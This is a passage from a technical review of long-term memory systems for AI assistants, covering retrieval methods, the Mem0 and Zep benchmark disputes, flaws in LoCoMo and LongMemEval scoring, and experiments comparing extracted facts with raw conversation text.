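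Priya's case is a little easier, because people often discuss restaurants and food allergies together, and an embedding may reflect that. But the refused dinner, her home in Ghent and any restaurants the assistant has suggested before would probably all rank higher than the allergy. If the reader receives only five records, the allergy could be left out.

### Indexing by entity and property

*EnSIMem* deals mainly with differences in wording and with questions that need several facts. It divides the conversation into episodes, each a run of consecutive turns on one theme. A model then writes index entries that give an entity, its type and its properties, with a link to the source turns. An entry for Priya might read:

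[Priya] [person] [allergy: peanuts, even traces] → episode of 3 March

When a question arrives, the system takes three steps:

1. A model lists the evidence the question requires, in the same form of entity, type and property. It also decides whether one fact is enough or whether the question calls for a comparison, a combination or a complete list.
2. The system looks up matching entries. It also runs an embedding search over the index, in case the properties have different names.
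3. It keeps retrieving until it has covered the requirements, and then gives the reader the original turns.

The properties must be general enough to match different wordings but specific enough to tell events apart. In the paper's example, "took a helicopter to Chicago" becomes two properties, a destination and a means of transport, so a question about how the person travelled can match the means of transport. On the 88 questions, this intermediate level of generality scored 96.59%, while properties close to the original wording scored 92.05% and very broad ones 90.91%.

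On the same questions, embedding search alone scored 86.36%, ten points lower than the full method. But that search ranked whole episodes, so some of the gap may come from searching long passages instead of short index entries. On the complete benchmarks, EnSIMem scored 90.6% on LoCoMo and 92.8% on LongMemEval, compared with 86.3% and 87.4% for Memora, the best of the other systems listed. EnSIMem took an average of 14.4 seconds per LoCoMo question, including 10.3 seconds for planning.

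For the dinner booking, the model will find the allergy through the index if the list it makes in the first step includes dietary restrictions, but will miss it if it lists only a location and a preferred cuisine.

### Imagining what the task will require

*Thinking Ahead* (Chopra, Chintalapudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces prospection-guided retrieval, in which a model generates the steps a task might involve and uses each one as a search query. For Priya's request, the steps might include choosing a restaurant near her home, checking dietary needs and reserving a table. "Check dietary needs" is much closer to the allergy record than her own message is. The model then revises the plan based on the search results. After finding the allergy record, it might add a step to ask about traces in the kitchen, and searching with that step should find the record of the dinner she refused. The process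 stops when a round finds fewer than five new facts, or after ten rounds.

In one of the paper's test cases, a user asks whether to pre-order a computer game. The relevant memories are about an overheating graphics card, money set aside for a trip, the cost of an upcoming course and a promise to finish another game first. None is about the new game, but each could come up when someone thinks through the purchase.

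Chopra and colleagues built a benchmark called MemoryQuest from 535 such requests, each needing three to five facts with little similarity to the request. Their method found 72.3% of the needed facts, compared with 58% for a plain embedding search using only the original request and 25.6% for a version of Mem0 that stores memories in a graph. The nearly threefold improvement they report is over Mem0, and the gain over the plain search is much smaller. Some of that smaller gain may come from returning more facts, since their method returned about 35 per request and the plain search returned 20.

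The method found every needed fact for only 32.6% of requests and used nearly five model calls per request. MemoryQuest is deliberately difficult, but a search that misses more than a quarter of the relevant facts is still too unreliable for information as important as a serious allergy.

*Jetriever* suggests starting from the memories instead. A system can inspect every memory it has stored, even though nobody can list every possible hazard in advance. An even simpler option for a few critical facts, such as Priya's allergy, is a profile that the agent loads at the start of each conversation.

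### Searching broadly and selecting afterwards

*LazyMem* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) stores the conversation unchanged and selects messages only when a question arrives. It runs both searches, merges the rankings and applies a cross-encoder, but keeps up to 50 messages instead of the usual handful. It adds the two messages before and after each one for context, then divides the result into windows of at most eight messages.

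A small language model processes the windows in parallel. It decides whether to keep each message and shortens those it keeps to the parts that matter for the question. The reader receives the shortened messages in chronological order. This makes the system more likely to find Priya's allergy, because her remark only has to rank in the top 50 for a language model to read it alongside her request.

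The table shows results on 100 LongMemEval questions, with the same model as reader throughout. StructMem builds its memories at write time.

| Method | Correct answers (%) | Memory tokens given to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50 messages, unprocessed | 75 | 14,628 |
| StructMem | 82 | 4,483 |
| LazyMem with a trained 4-billion-parameter model | 85 | 213 |
| LazyMem with an untrained 32-billion-parameter model | 93 | 1,041 |

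The small model had trained on other LongMemEval questions. On LoCoMo, which it had not trained on, it scored 68%, compared with 67% for giving the reader the top 20 messages. It shortened the input there but did little to improve the answers.

Selecting at read time can also lose details. On LongMemEval questions that needed several sessions, accuracy was 93% with the larger model but 67% with the small one. The small model usually kept the right messages but cut details that mattered only when combined. The original messages remain in the store, though, so a bad cut affects only that answer.

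LazyMem scored 67% on questions about preferences, while StructMem and Mem0 scored 83%. Yu and colleagues suggest that lasting profiles may suit these questions better, but the test included only six such questions, so the difference is a single answer. Speed is a clearer drawback, since LazyMem averaged 40.9 seconds per question with the small model, compared with 30.2 seconds for the unprocessed top 50.

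### Letting the agent search repeatedly

An agent can also run the search itself, read the results and decide what to look for next. For the booking, it might first search for Priya's past restaurant plans and find the dinner she refused. The remark about the kitchen would give it a reason to search for allergies, and it would then find what she said in March.

In August 2025 Letta, the company behind MemGPT, tested this approach on LoCoMo without extracting facts. It put the conversations into files, which an agent running GPT-4o mini could search by embedding or with grep before submitting an answer. The agent had to start with an embedding search, but it wrote its own queries and decided when to stop. The agent scored 74.0%, while Mem0 had reported 68.5% for its best version, which stored extracted memories in a graph.

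The result shows that even a fairly weak model can search a conversation well enough to compete with a specialised memory system. It doesn't show that storing the original text is better than storing extracted facts, because Letta's agent differed from Mem0 in both what it searched and how it searched. Separating the two effects would have required running the same agent over extracted facts. Letta's software also computed embeddings for the files, so they were more than plain text. The two scores come from separate tests by competing companies.

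Later experiments help isolate the effect of repeated searching. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App*, let an agent running GPT-5-mini make up to four rounds of keyword searches in unmodified chat logs. Each result included the neighbouring turns, and the agent could limit a search by date. The system also favoured sessions with several matches and skipped sessions it had already returned.

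The agent scored 93.2% on 50 questions from LongMemEval-S and 89.3% on 15 questions with histories of about 500,000 tokens. When Li and colleagues allowed only one search and passed all its results to the reader, the scores fell by 8.5 and 20.4 points. The larger drop amounts to about three questions, so its size is uncertain. Searching repeatedly was not enough on its own. An agent that could search repeatedly but saw only the matching turns, with none of the other aids, scored 78.7% on LongMemEval-S, compared with 84.7% for a single search with neighbouring turns.

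Jiang and colleagues tested repeated searching on memories stored in MemOS, which their company develops. A model could send several queries at once, search again to fill a specific gap or discard irrelevant results. The table compares repeated and single searches on LoCoMo.

| Search method | Needed evidence among the top five (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single embedding search | 73.0 | 80.5 |
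| Repeated, small model trained on examples | 78.8 | 78.5 |
| Repeated, the same model after reinforcement learning | 80.6 | 83.0 |
| Repeated, DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 82.5 | 84.7 |

The small model trained only on examples found more evidence than the single search but gave fewer correct answers, so repeated searching helps only if the model does it well. With the better models, repeated searching improved answers even though the store held processed memories instead of the original conversation. Letta's lead over Mem0 could therefore come entirely from how its agent searched.

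## What benchmark scores show and do not show

Letta's 74.0% is one of many LoCoMo scores that memory companies have published for their own products, often next to a lower score for a competitor. These scores conflict. In 2025, Zep and Mem0 published four figures for Zep's LoCoMo accuracy, ranging from 58.44% to 84%. The companies ran the test differently, and the test has faults.

### The dispute between Mem0 and Zep

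The argument started with the paper that introduced Mem0, in which Chhikara and colleagues compared Mem0 with other systems on LoCoMo's 1,540 non-adversarial questions, running each method ten times. The last column of the table gives the time within which 95% of answers arrived.

| Method | Correct answers (%) | Tokens given to the reader | Response time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-context baseline | 72.90 | 26,031 | 17.1 |
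| Mem0 with a graph | 68.44 | 3,616 | 2.6 |
| Mem0 | 66.88 | 1,764 | 1.4 |
| Zep | 65.99 | 3,911 | 2.9 |
| Best simple passage retrieval | 60.97 | About 512 | 1.9 |

On this test, Mem0's best version scored more than four points lower than the full-context baseline, though it used less time and fewer tokens. Chhikara and colleagues acknowledge the gap and argue that Mem0 offers a better balance of accuracy and speed. That is reasonable for a live assistant, since few people would wait 17 seconds for the baseline's slightly better answer.

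Zep objected to its own score. In Zep's *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics*, the company argued that Mem0's researchers had made three mistakes in setting up its product:

- They gave both speakers the role of user, so Zep probably treated them as one person whose identity kept changing.
- They added dates to the text of messages instead of using Zep's date field, which interfered with its handling of time.
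- They ran Zep's searches one after another instead of in parallel, which made it slower but wouldn't affect its answers.

Zep first claimed a score of 84%. According to the blog post *26% accuracy boost*, Mem0 co-founder Deshraj Yadav replied on GitHub with a recalculated score of 58.44% and objected to Zep's inclusion of the adversarial questions. *ATANT v1.1* (Tanguturi, 2026) quotes the rule that Mem0 set out in May 2025, which divides the correct answers in the four non-adversarial categories by the number of questions in those categories. Under this rule, a system with 900 correct answers out of 1,540 scores 58.44%. Adding 394 correct answers to adversarial questions while still dividing by 1,540 would raise the score to 84%.

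Zep then acknowledged a calculation error and corrected the score in its article to 75.14%. That is 6.7 points above Mem0's best result in the 2025 paper. Zep calls this a 10% lead because it measures the difference relative to Mem0's score. The corrected score is still almost 17 points above Mem0's recalculation. Both figures come from companies with a product to sell.

### The companies' 2026 scores

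Mem0 reports 92.5% on LoCoMo and 94.4% on LongMemEval for its April 2026 version, compared with 71.4% and 67.8% for its old algorithm. On BEAM, a newer test with much longer conversations, it reports 64.1% at 1 million tokens and 48.6% at 10 million.

These results depend on a large retrieval budget. According to Mem0's documentation, the system retrieves the 200 highest-ranked memories for each question, which total just under 7,000 tokens, compared with 1,764 in the 2025 paper. Even by Mem0's own count of 26,000 tokens per LoCoMo conversation, the retrieved memories are now more than a quarter as long as the conversation they come from.

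Mem0 also says the scores come from its managed platform, which includes proprietary improvements missing from the open-source version. Other researchers can run the company's evaluation code, but they can't inspect the whole system that produced the scores. Tanguturi lists reports from May 2025 and January 2026 by users who couldn't reproduce Mem0's earlier LoCoMo results.

A retrieval score can become meaningless if the system retrieves enough items per question. *Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory* (2026) describes how MemPalace reached 100% on LoCoMo by retrieving 50 items per question, in effect the entire conversation. With ten items, it found 60.3% of the evidence, and adding keyword search and reranking raised this to 88.9%. MemPalace's maintainers withdrew the disputed figures after an independent researcher pointed out the problem.

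Mem0 and Zep still publish conflicting comparisons. In April 2026, Mem0 claimed a score of 93.4% on LongMemEval against 71.2% for Zep, but acknowledged that the test conditions differed. Zep's figure came from its 2025 paper, which used GPT-4o as the reader. Zep's *Agent memory built for production* reports LongMemEval scores of 90.2% for Zep and 90.4% for Mem0, but it uses Mem0's result with 50 memories rather than the one with 200. On LoCoMo, Zep claims 94.7% against 91.6% for Mem0, which has since reported 92.5%.

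### Conversations that don't fit in a prompt

LoCoMo conversations and LongMemEval-S histories are short enough for current models to read in full. A high score on either test therefore doesn't show that a system could handle years of conversation. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) introduces BEAM, a test of longer histories with 100 conversations of between 100,000 and 10 million tokens and 20 questions about each.

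Many earlier tests create long conversations by joining unrelated sessions, which makes the relevant part easier to pick out. In BEAM, a model plans a continuous story with a user, family, friends and a timeline, and models then write both sides of the conversation. The questions test ten abilities. Seven appear in other tests, such as following preferences and abstaining. The three new ones are putting events in order, following an instruction given much earlier, and dealing with contradictions. If Priya said in March that she had never visited Ghent and in July that she had studied there, a good answer about her time in Ghent would point out the conflict.

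Human annotators divide each ideal answer into small criteria. A judge model gives each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, and the question's score is the average. If a question has two criteria, an answer that fully meets one and half meets the other scores 0.75. Mem0's 64.1% is an average that includes partial credit, so it doesn't mean that 64.1% of its answers were fully correct. Questions about the order of events are scored with a separate measure that compares two sequences.

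Tavakoli and colleagues also tested LIGHT, their own method, which combines retrieved passages, recent messages and running notes. With Llama 4 Maverick answering the questions, LIGHT scored 33.6% at 1 million tokens and 26.6% at 10 million. The same model scored 25.9% and 10.4% with the conversation in its prompt, although at 10 million tokens only the most recent part fit. No method scored above 6% on contradictions at any length. Mem0's scores are much higher, but it chose its own models, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to its memory system.

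*Wontopos Tablet 2* (2026) suggests how much such choices matter. Its system scored 7.5 points below the best published BEAM result, and allowing repeated queries added 8.9 points to its score, more than that gap. Where the reader was known, the published results also used different readers.

### Wrong reference answers and a lenient judge

In March 2026, Penfield Labs checked LoCoMo's answer key against the conversations and found that the reference answers to 99 of the 1,540 questions (6.4%) were wrong (*We audited LoCoMo*, 2026). One reference answer is "Ferrari 488 GTB", but the conversation mentions only "this beauty", and the image caption describes a red sports car. The model name appears only in a search term used to find the picture, and no memory system receives that term. Another answer gives a Sunday as the date of "last Saturday". Twenty-four questions attribute a statement to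 the wrong speaker.

If the judge followed the answer key strictly, a perfect system would score about 93.6%. Zep scored 94.7%, which it could have done without cheating, because a lenient judge may accept a correct answer that conflicts with a wrong reference. But above about 93%, a higher score may come from matching the key's mistakes or from the judge's leniency rather than from better memory.

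Penfield Labs also tested the judge. They wrote a deliberately wrong answer to every question and had GPT-4o-mini mark the answers using a prompt from published evaluations. It accepted 62.81%. These answers were vague, with the right topic but none of the required details. When an answer contained a specific error, such as a wrong name or date, the judge rejected it about 89% of the time.

The 62.81% therefore shows a bias toward systems that find the right part of a conversation but lose the details, not how many wrong answers the judge accepts in ordinary use. For the question "What is Priya allergic to?", such a judge might accept "She has a food allergy that she takes seriously," which doesn't tell an agent ordering her dinner which food to avoid.

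### Category labels and refusals

Mem0 has changed its labels for LoCoMo's question types, so comparing its scores for individual types across publications can be misleading. The totals in its 2025 paper add up only if "open-domain" refers to the 841 questions that most papers call single-hop. In its April 2026 comparison with Zep, those questions must be labelled "single-hop" for the totals to add up. Mem0's score on the 841 questions rose from 72.93% to 92.3%. Comparing the two scores labelled "single-hop" would instead show a rise from 67.13% to 92.3%, because the earlier score covers different questions.

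Many developers leave out the adversarial questions partly because they are awkward to score. Tanguturi found that 444 of the 446 have an empty reference answer, since the right response is to decline. Scoring code in Mem0's repository marked every response to such a question as wrong, including correct refusals. AutoMem, another memory project, scored 100% on these questions because its program compared each response with an empty string, which matches any text.

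Leaving these questions out hides a serious weakness. *MemForest* (2026) scored them separately, using three open-weight models as readers. Depending on the reader, Mem0 handled 13.9% to 22.4% of them correctly, and a locally run version of Zep handled 6.7% to 11.4%. Stronger readers would probably decline more often. Still, a system with a high LoCoMo score could easily answer "Which race was Priya training for?" with the name of Tomas's marathon.

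### Marking the same answers twice

Even with a perfect answer key, a score based on a limited number of questions is uncertain. If a system answers a share *p* of *n* independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(*p* (1 − *p*) / *n*)

and the true figure usually lies within about two standard errors. For a score of 93.8% on the 500 questions of LongMemEval-S, that is about 2 points either way. CortexDB, a memory company, claims first place with exactly this score, ahead of Mem0's 93.4%. The difference is two questions.

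Repeated runs don't remove this uncertainty. Chhikara and colleagues report a score of 66.88% for Mem0 on LoCoMo, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points over ten runs, but every run used the same questions. By the formula, a different set of 1,540 questions could move the score by more than 2 points. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the questions come from only ten conversations and so aren't independent.

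The judge and reader also add variation. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (Chanhnourack, 2026) measured this with a memory product called Archivist. Two complete runs on LongMemEval-S, with Claude Opus as the reader, produced 479 and 475 correct answers out of 500. When the same judge marked the first run's answers again, three verdicts changed and the total became 478. CortexDB's margin over Mem0 is smaller than this variation.

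Chanhnourack also gave different readers the same retrieved sessions. The weakest, a model with 30 billion parameters, answered 93 questions correctly, although a technical fault may have contributed to its low score. The four strongest answered between 465 and 479 correctly, a range of 2.8 percentage points. The readers also had different tools and extra instructions, so the models may not explain the whole difference.

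Changing the judge can reverse a ranking. With GPT-4o as the judge, Claude Opus led GPT-6.1 Sol by 479 to 474, but with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, Sol led by 471 to 469. The reversal came entirely from the 30 questions that call for abstention, where GPT-4o accepted 27 of Opus's responses and Sonnet accepted 20.

Some published scores differ for simpler reasons. The company Mastra reported 94.87% on LongMemEval by averaging its scores for the question types, which gives 30 preference questions the same weight as 133 temporal ones. Its system answered 468 of the 500 questions correctly, or 93.6%. Another project reported 481 correct answers, but its system received only the sessions that contained the evidence, so it had almost nothing to search.

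Chanhnourack developed Archivist using the same 500 questions used to test it, so its high score is weak evidence of how it would perform on new conversations. This problem doesn't affect the results of marking the same answers again, because only the judge's verdicts changed.

### Accuracy, cost and speed

A system can raise its accuracy by reading more text, searching more often or using a more expensive model. Rathi, Yadav and Singh (2026) argue in *DolphinBench* that a score means little without the system's cost and response time. They work for Mem0, and Yadav is the co-founder who challenged Zep's score. Results on their benchmark must include the total cost of building and using the memory and the median time per task.

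DolphinBench also replaces questions with tasks, because a question reveals that there is something to remember. In one task, a user who is out early asks the agent to order a small latte. The agent has to order from Blue Bottle, because the user once mentioned going there when out early enough. The 600 tasks are based on three invented people with about 500,000 tokens of messages each. Rathi and colleagues kept a task only if an agent succeeded both times it was run with the relevant messages and failed both times it was run without them.

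The table shows results for five memory systems in an agent program called Hermes. The costs and times are for GPT-5.6-Luna.

| Memory system | Tasks completed, GPT-5.6-Luna (%) | Total cost ($) | Median time (seconds) | Tasks completed, MiniMax M3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built into Hermes | 65.67 | 61.48 | 44.4 | 26.50 |
| Mem0 | 70.67 | 96.21 | 37.7 | 47.83 |
| Hindsight | 69.50 | 84.65 | 55.3 | 41.00 |
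| Honcho | 68.50 | 142.85 | 44.7 | 47.33 |
| Supermemory | 59.17 | 345.64 | 52.7 | 20.00 |

With GPT-5.6-Luna, Mem0 completed 30 more tasks than the built-in memory and cost $34.73 more, or about $1.16 per extra task. Hindsight completed 23 more than the built-in memory at about $1.01 per extra task, but it was much slower. Supermemory was the most expensive and the least accurate. An accuracy ranking alone would not show these differences in cost and speed.

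The results support reporting costs more strongly than they support Mem0's first place. Mem0 led Hindsight by seven tasks out of 600, and Mem0's own staff designed the test. In a different program, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5, Honcho came first with 35.83% to Mem0's 32.33%. Rathi and colleagues also used GPT-5.6-Luna to decide which tasks to keep, and this may have favoured that model over the others.

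### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

A comparison of memory systems has to keep the following the same for every system:

- **The material:** the same conversations, questions and corrected reference answers, with the same categories included. LongMemEval's maintainers released a cleaned version in September 2025, so even the name of the test isn't enough.
- **The reader:** the same model, instructions and tools.
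- **The judge:** the same model and instructions, marking the same part of each response. In one of Chanhnourack's tests on LoCoMo, an improvement of 2.02 points in F1 disappeared when the program scored only the final answer line instead of the whole response.
- **The retrieval budget:** the same number of tokens and searches. A limit on the number of records is not enough, because one system's record may be a sentence and another's a whole session.
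- **The starting point:** an empty store at the beginning of each run.

*ZenBrain* (2026) illustrates the last two points. In its comparison of four systems, the judges saw ten facts per question for two systems and five for the other two, and Mem0's store kept its contents between runs. *ZenBrain* concludes that its results don't support a ranking. *SelfMem* (2026) comes closer to a fair test on BEAM by using the same conversations, questions, reader and judge for every system.

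Each company should also be able to check how others have configured its product, since Zep complained that Mem0 had set up Zep's product wrongly. Publishing the verdict on every question helps because other researchers can then examine the questions on which two systems disagree. Chanhnourack did this when comparing Archivist's full method with a simpler search that supplied at most ten sessions, using GPT-6.1 Sol as the reader. The full method answered 474 questions correctly and the simpler search answered 454. The full method was right on 23 questions that the simpler search got wrong, and wrong on 3 that the simpler search got right, a split that chance alone would rarely produce.

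Even this experiment changed several things at once. The full method supplied up to six more sessions, an index of the evidence and extra instructions, so the result doesn't show which of them helped. Measuring the effect of extracted facts alone requires experiments that change only what the system stores.

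## Do extracted facts work better than the original text?

Extracting facts is worthwhile only if they are easier to find or use than the conversation they came from. There are good reasons to expect that they are. For example, the extracted fact "Priya's brother Tomas hurt his knee on 8 May 2026" contains a date someone might search for, while the original remark contains only "last Friday" and is surrounded by other talk. But extraction can also lose details, and only an experiment can show which effect is larger.

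### One system with two stores

*CogCanvas* (An, 2026) first presented its memory system as an improvement on ordinary retrieval, reporting that extracted records scored 34.7% on LoCoMo, compared with 25.6% for raw passages. Later experiments ran both through the CogCanvas pipeline, changing only what it stored, and the raw passages scored higher.

GPT-4o-mini built the first store by reading 40 turns at a time and writing typed records, such as events, relationships and decisions. Each record held a self-contained statement, an exact quotation, some surrounding context and any time expressions. A second pass checked for missed information. The other store held verbatim 512-character chunks, each overlapping the next by 100 characters and labelled with its session date.

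The remaining steps were the same for both. A search by meaning and keyword found 30 candidates, a reranker chose 15 of them, GPT-4o answered, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answer.

| Questions | Number | Verbatim chunks (% correct) | Extracted records (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, multi-hop | 282 | 35.5 | 22.3 |
| LoCoMo, temporal | 321 | 50.2 | 31.2 |
| LoCoMo, open-domain | 96 | 47.9 | 34.4 |
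| LoCoMo, these three types together | 699 | 43.9 | 28.0 |
| LoCoMo, single-hop | 841 | 82.6 | 49.3 |
| LongMemEval-S, single-session | 150 | 84.7 | 50.7 |
| LongMemEval-S, multi-session | 121 | 62.8 | 34.7 |
| LongMemEval-S, temporal | 127 | 50.4 | 36.2 |
| LongMemEval-S, knowledge update | 72 | 77.8 | 69.4 |
| LongMemEval-S, abstention | 30 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| LongMemEval-S, all | 500 | 67.4 | 45.4 |

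An's main LoCoMo result leaves out the single-hop questions, where the difference was largest. With them included, chunks scored 65.1% and records 39.7%. On LongMemEval-S, chunks were right and records wrong on 152 questions, and the reverse was true on 42. On knowledge updates, where one might expect extraction to do best, the gap was only six questions, which could be due to chance.

Keeping the original words was not enough to get these scores. A simpler search over raw chunks, also tested by An, scored 27.6% on the 699 LoCoMo questions, about the same as the extracted records. Its chunks had no explicit session dates, which makes a phrase like "last Friday" hard to interpret, and it answered only 14.0% of the temporal questions correctly.

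### Ruling out other explanations

Chunks and records differ in more than wording. For instance, the chunks were longer, so the reader received an average of 2,127 tokens per question with chunks and 1,191 with records. An tested such differences one at a time on the 699 LoCoMo questions.

| Change | Verbatim chunks (%) | Extracted records (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9 | 28.0 |
| Chunks no longer overlap | 42.8 | 28.0 |
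| Up to 60 records per question, within 2,000 tokens | 43.9 | 29.2 |
| Search by embedding only | 41.8 | 27.5 |
| Extraction from a whole session at a time | 43.9 | 29.2 |
| New examples in the extraction prompt | 43.9 | 28.5 |
| Claude models as reader and extractor | 53.9 | 33.2 |

The original extraction prompt contained examples modelled on LoCoMo, one of which overlapped with a test question. These examples should have helped the extracted records, but replacing them made almost no difference. CogCanvas can also link related items in a graph and follow the links during a search. Originally, only the records used this feature, and adding it to the chunks changed their score only slightly, from 43.9% to 43.1%. Seven judge models from five companies all rated the answers from chunks higher, by 13 to 17 points.

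Passage length was harder to separate from wording. Another store held the original sentences, grouped into pieces of at most 160 characters, about as short as the extracted records. GPT-4o-mini was the reader in this test.

| Store | Tokens per question | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim chunks | 2,127 | 42.8 |
| Original sentences, 38 pieces | 2,140 | 36.2 |
| Original sentences, 15 pieces | 1,010 | 32.2 |
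| Extracted records | 1,159 | 26.5 |

In the table, the 16.3-point gap between chunks and records has three parts. Using the original wording raised the score by 5.7 points when the pieces were short and the amount of text was similar. Adding more text raised it by another 4.0 points, and using longer passages by another 6.6. An attributes most of those 4.0 points to wording too, because giving the reader more extracted records had raised the records' score by only 1.2 points. If An is right, wording explains more than half of the gap; otherwise, passage length matters slightly more than wording. The 38-piece result comes from a later run, and An found that repeating an identical test months apart could shift a score by 1 to 3.7 points.

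In a different experiment, An deleted words from the chunks at random. Accuracy fell steadily, from 43.9% with the full text to 9.0% with a fifth of it. No extractor deletes words at random, so An repeated the test with a compression tool that tries to remove the least informative ones. Removing a quarter of the text barely lowered accuracy, from 47.4% to 46.9%, but removing half lowered it to 36.9%.

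### A stronger extractor and a commercial one

A poor extractor could also explain the result. One test replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4o as the extractor for three of the LoCoMo conversations, and the records' score on 185 questions rose only from 29.7% to 30.3%. This is weak evidence about better models in general, because the sample is small and GPT-4o dates from 2024.

An also tested the official Mem0 software, using GPT-4o both to extract facts and to answer LoCoMo's 1,540 non-adversarial questions. Mem0 supplied 30 memories per question and the other store supplied 15 chunks. Mem0 scored 54.7%, the chunks 69.9% and the full transcript 74.4%. Temporal questions accounted for more than half of the chunks' lead over Mem0, although they are a fifth of the test. Accuracy on them was 59.2% with the chunks and 19.3% with Mem0. On multi-hop questions the two were almost level, at 46.5% and 44.3%.

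Lost dates therefore seem to have been Mem0's main problem in this test, and a developer could address that while still extracting facts. The test also provides little evidence of how Mem0 performs with the settings behind its own recent scores, which depend on 200 memories per question.

Other losses are harder to prevent, because the extractor has to identify which details matter. In one LoCoMo conversation, CogCanvas never recorded as a fact that Caroline was single. The words survived only as context in a record about something else. An also found that the extractor tended to miss feelings, casual references to time, and things people did not want.

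### Storing both

An then put the extracted records and the chunks into one store. This scored 42.5% on LoCoMo, compared with 43.9% for chunks alone, and 64.6% on LongMemEval-S, compared with 67.4%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The damage therefore comes from discarding the original text, but adding the records brought no benefit when they and the chunks shared the same 15 places.

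Extraction made each question cheaper to answer. Answering the 699 LoCoMo questions with GPT-4o cost $2.33 with records, including $0.13 for extraction, and $3.84 with chunks. Since the records produced fewer correct answers, the cost per 1,000 correct answers was nearly the same, at $11.90 with records and $12.50 with chunks. With the cheaper GPT-4o-mini as reader, the whole run cost $0.27 with records and $0.23 with chunks. Extraction is a one-time cost, so records would compare better on cost if people asked many more questions about the same history.

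The records had a clearer advantage on questions with no answer. On LoCoMo's 446 adversarial questions, the reader correctly declined 15.0% of the time with records and 6.5% with chunks, though both rates are very low. A search of the original dialogue is likely to return something that looks like an answer, and the reader may repeat it. A sparser store returns such text less often. An sees this as a benefit of storing less, not of extracting better.

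One attempt to fix the problem made the reader decline to answer when the reranker's best score was low. Correct refusals rose from 10.8% to 55.6%, but accuracy on answerable questions fell from 43.1% to 25.3%. Having a model check the evidence before answering, or check the answer afterwards, involved a similar trade-off.

### A test that extraction won

Extracted records did win one of An's tests. For this test, An generated 50 conversations of 50 turns, each with four facts planted among filler. The questions asked why someone made a decision or what a fact had affected. An answer passed if it contained at least 80% of the expected keywords.

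With extracted records, 81.0% of answers passed. Before chunk size was increased, the best result with raw text was 55.5%, and the chunk pipeline that had won on LoCoMo reached only 25.0%. Larger chunks raised simple retrieval to 63.0%, still 18 points below extracted records.

The planted facts suited the extractor because each was a complete statement, made once, that fit one of CogCanvas's categories. Each therefore became exactly one record, and the extractor hardly had to judge what was important. One fact was the instruction "use type hints everywhere" (type hints are a way of labelling data in program code). A summary reduced it to a preference for type hints, but the extracted record kept "everywhere" because it included the exact quotation. Priya's "even traces" would probably survive too if she stated it as plainly.

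Some real conversations are like this, for example when a user gives a coding agent a list of rules. But on the multi-hop questions in LoCoMo, where people mention things in passing, An's chunks scored 13.1 points higher.

### Three stores and three ways of searching

Yuan and colleagues tested three ways of storing dialogue and three ways of searching it. They stored raw chunks of three turns, facts extracted in the style of Mem0, or one summary per session. GPT-5-mini wrote the facts and summaries. It also answered LoCoMo's 1,540 non-adversarial questions, using the top five search results for each. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

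| Store | Embedding search | Keyword search | Both, with reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chunks | 77.9 | 59.2 | 81.1 |
| Extracted facts | 72.2 | 49.4 | 77.3 |
| Session summaries | 70.1 | 62.7 | 73.3 |
| Average | 73.4 | 57.1 | 77.2 |

Raw chunks scored highest with two of the three search methods, and summaries scored highest with the third, keyword search. Even with plain embedding search, raw chunks scored slightly higher than extracted facts with reranking (77.9% to 77.3%), and they needed no language model until the answering step.

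Yuan and colleagues conclude that retrieval matters much more than storage, because the average varied by 20 points between search methods and, by their account, only 3 to 8 points between stores. Their table supports this less strongly than the summary suggests. With keyword search, summaries beat facts by 13.3 points, well above the reported range. Most of the 20-point difference comes from the poor results of keyword search on its own. Moving from embedding search to the combined method raised the average by 3.8 points, while raw chunks and facts differed by 5.7 points with embedding search and 3.8 with the combined method. For a developer who would never rely on keywords alone, storage and retrieval look about equally important.

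They also had a model sort the wrong answers into three classes:

- **Retrieval failure:** the reader did not receive enough information to answer.
- **Utilisation failure:** the reader received something relevant but still answered incorrectly.
- **Hallucination:** the answer contradicted the retrieved records.

Retrieval failures were the most common. With the combined search, they affected 11.4% of all questions for raw chunks and 15.1% for extracted facts, while utilisation failures affected 6.2% and 6.9%. Not all retrieval failures are necessarily search errors, because they include cases where the store never contained the fact. Suppose Priya mentioned traces of peanut, but the extractor wrote only "Priya has a peanut allergy". If someone then asked whether traces were safe for her, no search could find the answer, and this would count as a retrieval failure. Raw chunks can't fail in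 this way, which may explain some of the difference between the two retrieval failure rates. Separating search errors from missing facts requires checking what the store contains at each stage.

The model's sorting of wrong answers is also biased towards retrieval errors. People classified 200 of the wrong answers by hand and attributed 39 to how the reader used its evidence. The model had attributed 16 of those 39 to retrieval.

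### Why the gaps differ so much

Both studies favour the original text, but by very different amounts.

| | An | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main LoCoMo questions | 699, without single-hop | 1,540 |
| Raw chunks | 512 characters | Three turns |
| Extracted records | Typed, with quotations | Free sentences |
| Extractor | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5-mini |
| Reader | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
| Items given to the reader | 15 | 5 |
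| Lead of raw chunks over extracted records | 15.9 points | 3.8 to 9.8 points |

The choice of questions helps explain why An's scores are lower overall, since single-hop questions are the easiest. It doesn't explain the difference in the gaps, because An's chunks led by about 25 points on the same 1,540 questions.

The number of items may explain part of it. Five chunks of three turns come to roughly 450 tokens, about a fifth of what An's reader received. An's test with short pieces suggests that original text benefits much more from a larger token budget than extracted records do, so a small budget should narrow the gap between them. But five facts are much shorter than five chunks, and Yuan and colleagues didn't compare the two at equal length.

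The models and the marking differed too. GPT-5-mini is newer than GPT-4o-mini and may have written better facts. An's judge was instructed to reject partial answers, while Yuan and colleagues asked theirs whether an answer was "correct or closer to the gold answer", which could give credit to a vague answer drawn from an incomplete fact. Human markers agreed with Yuan's judge on 92% of 200 answers, so leniency can't explain all of the difference in results.

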